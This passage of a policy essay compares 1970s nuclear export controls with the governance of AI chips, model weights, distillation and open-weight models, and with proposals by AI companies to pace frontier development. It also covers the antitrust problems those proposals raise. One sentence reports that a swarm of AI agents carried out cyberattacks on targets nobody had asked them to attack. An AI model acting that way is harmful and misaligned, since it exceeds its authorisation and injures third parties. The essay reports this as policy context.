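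Full-scope conditions would be easiest to impose on buyers with no chip industry, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. China could refuse them and use its own chips, as India refused and used its own uranium. India gave up a great deal of electricity by refusing, but China might give up less, depending on how good its chips become.

### Do controls help Chinese chipmakers?

Critics say refusing exports creates the competitor it is meant to hold back. When the Biden administration was preparing the Diffusion Rule, ITIF (2025), a technology policy institute in Washington, warned that limits on American sales would give Chinese suppliers "an open door" in other countries. Huang has called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says limits on sales push Chinese toolmakers to develop faster. All three arguments suit companies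 that want to sell, but they may still be right.

Supporters reply that China can't yet replace what it loses. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* criticized the rule's effect on allies but still judged in 2025 that Huawei was at least one to two generations behind Nvidia and short of manufacturing capacity. The AI company Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so has a stake, urged the government that year to keep control over where advanced chips go. McGuire wants Congress to keep Nvidia's newest chips out of China and sees the November rule as a good start.

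As a hypothetical example, if chips double in performance every two years and a country is four years behind, it needs 400,000 of its own chips to do the work of 100,000 of the best. That is expensive and takes a lot of electricity, but a rich government can do it, just as R. Scott Kemp argued that a country could make up for crude centrifuges by building more of them. The country's factories must also be able to make four times as many chips, so controls on chipmaking machines matter. These controls are probably the most valuable part of the American policy, and the part that depends most on the Dutch and the Japanese.

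Beijing's treatment of the H200 is awkward for both supporters and critics of export controls. If China restricts American chips when it can have them, selling it more will not keep it dependent for long, contrary to what Huang hopes. Critics can answer that China wants its own industry because it stopped trusting American supplies after the controls of 2022, as Brazil and Argentina did with enriched uranium in the 1970s. But both countries had wanted an independent nuclear industry before the Americans let them down, and China had also been subsidising chipmakers for years before 2022.

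In the earlier sales example, a seller stays strict only if it expects its rivals to do the same. Five allied governments might come to trust one another to stay strict, but they cannot expect the same of Huawei, which will have a strong incentive to offer easier terms once it has chips to spare. A suppliers' group would therefore work only until then, and it should be judged by what its members did with that time.

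### The charge of a cartel

Developing countries accused the London group of being a secret cartel, and a chip group would face the same complaint. Belfield acknowledges that his agreement could look like an unfair division between countries that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. The Diffusion Rule had already caused resentment in poor countries and also in Poland and the Baltic states, NATO members that it placed outside the group of closest allies.

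The nuclear suppliers had a better answer to this charge than chip suppliers would have. Most of their customers had renounced nuclear weapons by treaty in return for a promise of help with nuclear power. No country has renounced advanced AI or been promised chips by treaty. A buyer who was refused chips would therefore have no equivalent of Article IV to cite, but the suppliers would have no agreed rule to justify the refusal.

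The purpose of chip controls is also less clear than that of nuclear controls. Nuclear suppliers wanted to stop a weapon from spreading, and most governments shared that aim. The US government cites security, but it also speaks openly of keeping an American lead. When it licenses sales and takes a 25 per cent share, other governments can reasonably ask whether the chips were ever dangerous. Kissinger had the same problem when he opposed foreign reprocessing plants while promoting American reactors.

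### A group without the rival

The Soviet Union joined the United States and five other suppliers at the London talks because both powers already had nuclear weapons and neither wanted more countries to get them. Today's chip controls are aimed at a rival power, China. They look less like the Nuclear Suppliers Group than like COCOM, the Western committee on exports to communist countries, which Giscard did not want the London talks to resemble.

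An allied group like COCOM is feasible, because few governments would have to agree and most of them already have some controls. They could start with a shared control list and a promise to tell one another about export refusals, a step the nuclear suppliers did not take until 1992. That would help against companies like Megaspeed, since a company cut off by one supplier could not simply turn to another. Taiwan would complicate the arrangement because it makes most of the chips but belongs to none of the main export control groups. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, which has kept it out.

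A group that included China would need a different purpose. The plan of Hendrycks and his co-authors suggests keeping AI chips from terrorists, who might use them to train a model to design a virus. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain from that. As China's chips improve, its own exports will matter, and a rule that didn't cover them would leave a large gap. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the superpowers cooperated in the 1960s when each came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to itself, which gives some reason for hope.

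The Soviet Union could join the London group without giving up anything it needed, because nobody was trying to take away its reactors or its bombs. China, by contrast, would have to help police a trade from which the other members were excluding it, and it would probably ask for access to chips first. Belfield's proposed agreement would let China earn that access by accepting inspections, which the present controls do not. The United States would then have to let its main competitor buy the chips it has spent four years trying to withhold, and in December 2026 Congress was moving against such sales. Taiwan would be another obstacle, since China would be very unlikely to join a group in which Taiwan was represented as a government.

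## Could suppliers restrain the spread of AI models?

Chip controls affect who can train a large AI model. Once trained, a model can spread to other people in ways that a reactor or a reprocessing plant cannot.

### Copying, renting and imitating

Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, whereas a second reactor costs nearly as much to build as the first. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The recipient still needs chips to run the model but can skip the months of training.

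A company can also sell access to a model without handing over its weights. Customers send requests to the company's computers and get answers back. Nuclear suppliers tried something similar when they offered fuel services in place of enrichment and reprocessing plants. The seller of a model has more control than those suppliers had, because it can check each request, refuse some and close an account at once.

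But customers keep the answers, and a rival can learn from them. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, without ever seeing the strong model's weights. The developer needs a fairly good model to start with and chips to train it, but avoids some of the expensive research behind the original.

The London Guidelines' definition of technology would fit a file of model weights well, but not distillation, which is more like the knowledge a trainee retains. Their presumption about copied plants would be far too broad for AI. Most leading language models share one basic design, so every customer that trained its own model would be presumed to have copied its supplier's.

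### The American rule on weights

The United States tried to control exports of weights in January 2025 through the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would take roughly three months to perform that many operations. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could have moved weights more freely.

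The rule exempted models whose weights were already public, and closed models no more capable than the best public one. This was sensible, since a licence cannot protect what anyone can download. But each time a developer anywhere published the weights of a better model, the American government would have lost control over more of the closed ones.

In May 2025, the Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. American companies were unlikely to give their most valuable files to foreign customers anyway, so the rule would have mattered more when they wanted to run a model in a data centre abroad, where someone might steal it.

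An export licence cannot stop a thief from breaking into a company's computers in the exporting country and copying a model's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to make the security of weights a priority, along with the tracking of chips. The nuclear equivalent is physical protection, but stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the inventory, while the owner of a copied model still has the original and may never notice the theft.

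### Limits on customers

AI companies have restricted their customers more than the law requires. OpenAI cut off access from China in 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms from China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies were based. The strictest limit is to keep a model inside the company. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer think their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that Anthropic has pushed back its release schedule.

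Companies also try to prevent distillation. Their terms forbid customers from training competing models on the answers, and some companies hide most of a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. They also look for groups of accounts that behave alike. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so an individual account need not look suspicious. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its figures do not measure how much the exchanges improved their models.

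### Open-weight models a few months behind

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the best of these open-weight models are Chinese. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Near the end of 2026 the gap was still measured in months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote that the American lead was far shorter than the "many years" of slowdown he thinks safety requires. These comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so Chinese models probably trail the strongest unreleased models by more.

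If the gap is seven months, a company that refuses to give a customer its best model delays the customer's access to that level of ability by about seven months. Restraint can also shorten the lead. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese would catch up in 14 months. They might take longer, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from.

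A delay of a few months before a model's weights can be downloaded can be enough for a software company to fix the weaknesses that the model can find. The delay is less useful against a terrorist who is willing to wait. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that open weights increase the danger of misuse. But open weights also let small companies and poorer countries use AI without depending on a foreign seller, which is what many governments wanted from Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

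### Rivals who want to slow down together

Among AI developers, the closest parallel to the London talks is a call to slow development, which Anthropic's chief executive made on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company, then common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

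OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. On 29 September companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement by six firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the terms included "police yourselves".

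On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. The government could also block training or a release. Amodei still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

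As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, whereas the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. This difference is roughly what one would expect from the earlier sales example, since a company that waits loses ground to its rivals unless they wait too.

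An exporter in 1974 had little way of knowing whether its competitors were being strict, but embedded evaluators with an employee's access could confirm that a rival AI company had stopped using a new model for research. They could not do this in China unless Chinese companies let them in. Lifland therefore thinks a domestic slowdown is not enough and wants the United States to pause while it seeks an agreement with China.

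### Why companies cannot simply agree

The governments in London could agree on terms of trade because each set its own policy on export licences, and companies were legally required to comply even when a refused licence lost them an order. Companies that make such an agreement among themselves may break the law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause has this form, because competitors would promise to stop developing and releasing products.

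Safety may not be a good enough defence even if a court agrees to weigh it. An association of engineers once told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation.

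The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each decides alone to pause after a bad test result, there is no agreement to challenge. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test can still stop another's work. A formal pact carries the most risk, and the notifications, inspections and penalties that would make it reliable are also the best evidence that it exists.

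Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they allege the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on public statements and does not call the safety concerns fake. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a waiver from competition law. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence to argue that the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

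The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because public support for a general direction is much weaker than a binding promise. But the suit shows why a secret meeting like the one in London would be a poor model for companies.

In 1976, while the suppliers' group was meeting, Westinghouse sued 29 uranium producers for fixing prices, although several governments had encouraged their cartel. Official encouragement protects a company less than a legal order does, so a voluntary accord at the White House may not protect AI developers much from similar lawsuits. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at set thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei's proposed legislation would have the same advantage.

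### Safety rules or a moat?

The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase means that the leading companies want protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

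Most of the competition law specialists whose answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

Critics make a related charge against legislation, "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, argues that Amodei's rules would impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones cannot. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Anthropic Armageddon*, compares the plan to drug companies designing the approval process for cheaper generic versions, and predicts that the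 burden will fall on open-source models.

The charge is more convincing for audits and a power to block releases than for the proposed 60-to-90-day wait. Audits cost a small developer proportionately more, and a power to block releases would threaten companies that publish weights, since they cannot fix a problem afterwards. According to Lawfare, lawmakers have tried to spare smaller developers by applying some bills only above $500 million in annual revenue, but startups doubt that this frees them from the costs. The wait would mostly delay companies that already have the strongest models. France and West Germany also suspected American motives in the 1970s, with some reason, but reprocessing plants were still dangerous.

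### Which nuclear rules could carry over?

Several of the London conditions suit a model that its developer rents out. They work much less well once the weights are public.

| Nuclear rule | Rented model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of peaceful use | The company can compare requests with its terms | Nobody can check how people use the file |
| Consent to re-export | The company can forbid resale and close accounts | Anyone can pass the file on |
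| Safeguards | The company's records show who asked for what | There is no complete list of users |
| Physical protection | The company guards the weights | There is nothing left to guard |
| Consultation on suspicious buyers | Suppliers can report refusals to one another | There is no buyer to refuse |

Consultation would be the easiest first step. If one company rejects a customer for trying to design a virus, that customer can now open an account with another, just as Pakistan's buyers went from one maker of inverters to the next. The companies could warn one another, but a joint decision to refuse a customer might raise competition problems. Governments could run the exchange of warnings with less legal risk, as the nuclear suppliers do when they tell one another about licences they have refused.

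Suppliers could then agree on common conditions of access, which might include checks on a customer's identity and owners, a ban on resale and a minimum standard of security for weights. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei considers how slowly governments respond to AI. *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, by saanyaojha, summarises his answer as a coalition of democracies that coordinates export controls and safety standards. American companies make most of the leading closed models, so American law alone could impose many of these rules. A group without China would leave out the developers of the best open-weight models, and would be even less complete than a London group without France.

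China might have its own reasons to keep some models private, for example if they could help terrorists make a biological weapon. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could develop into consultation about dangerous models. Any rule on keeping models private would have to apply before publication, because a supplier cannot withdraw a file that thousands of people have copied. A developer that publishes its weights makes them available to every country at once, and to every customer that other companies have turned away, whereas West Germany's sale of an enrichment process supplied only Brazil.
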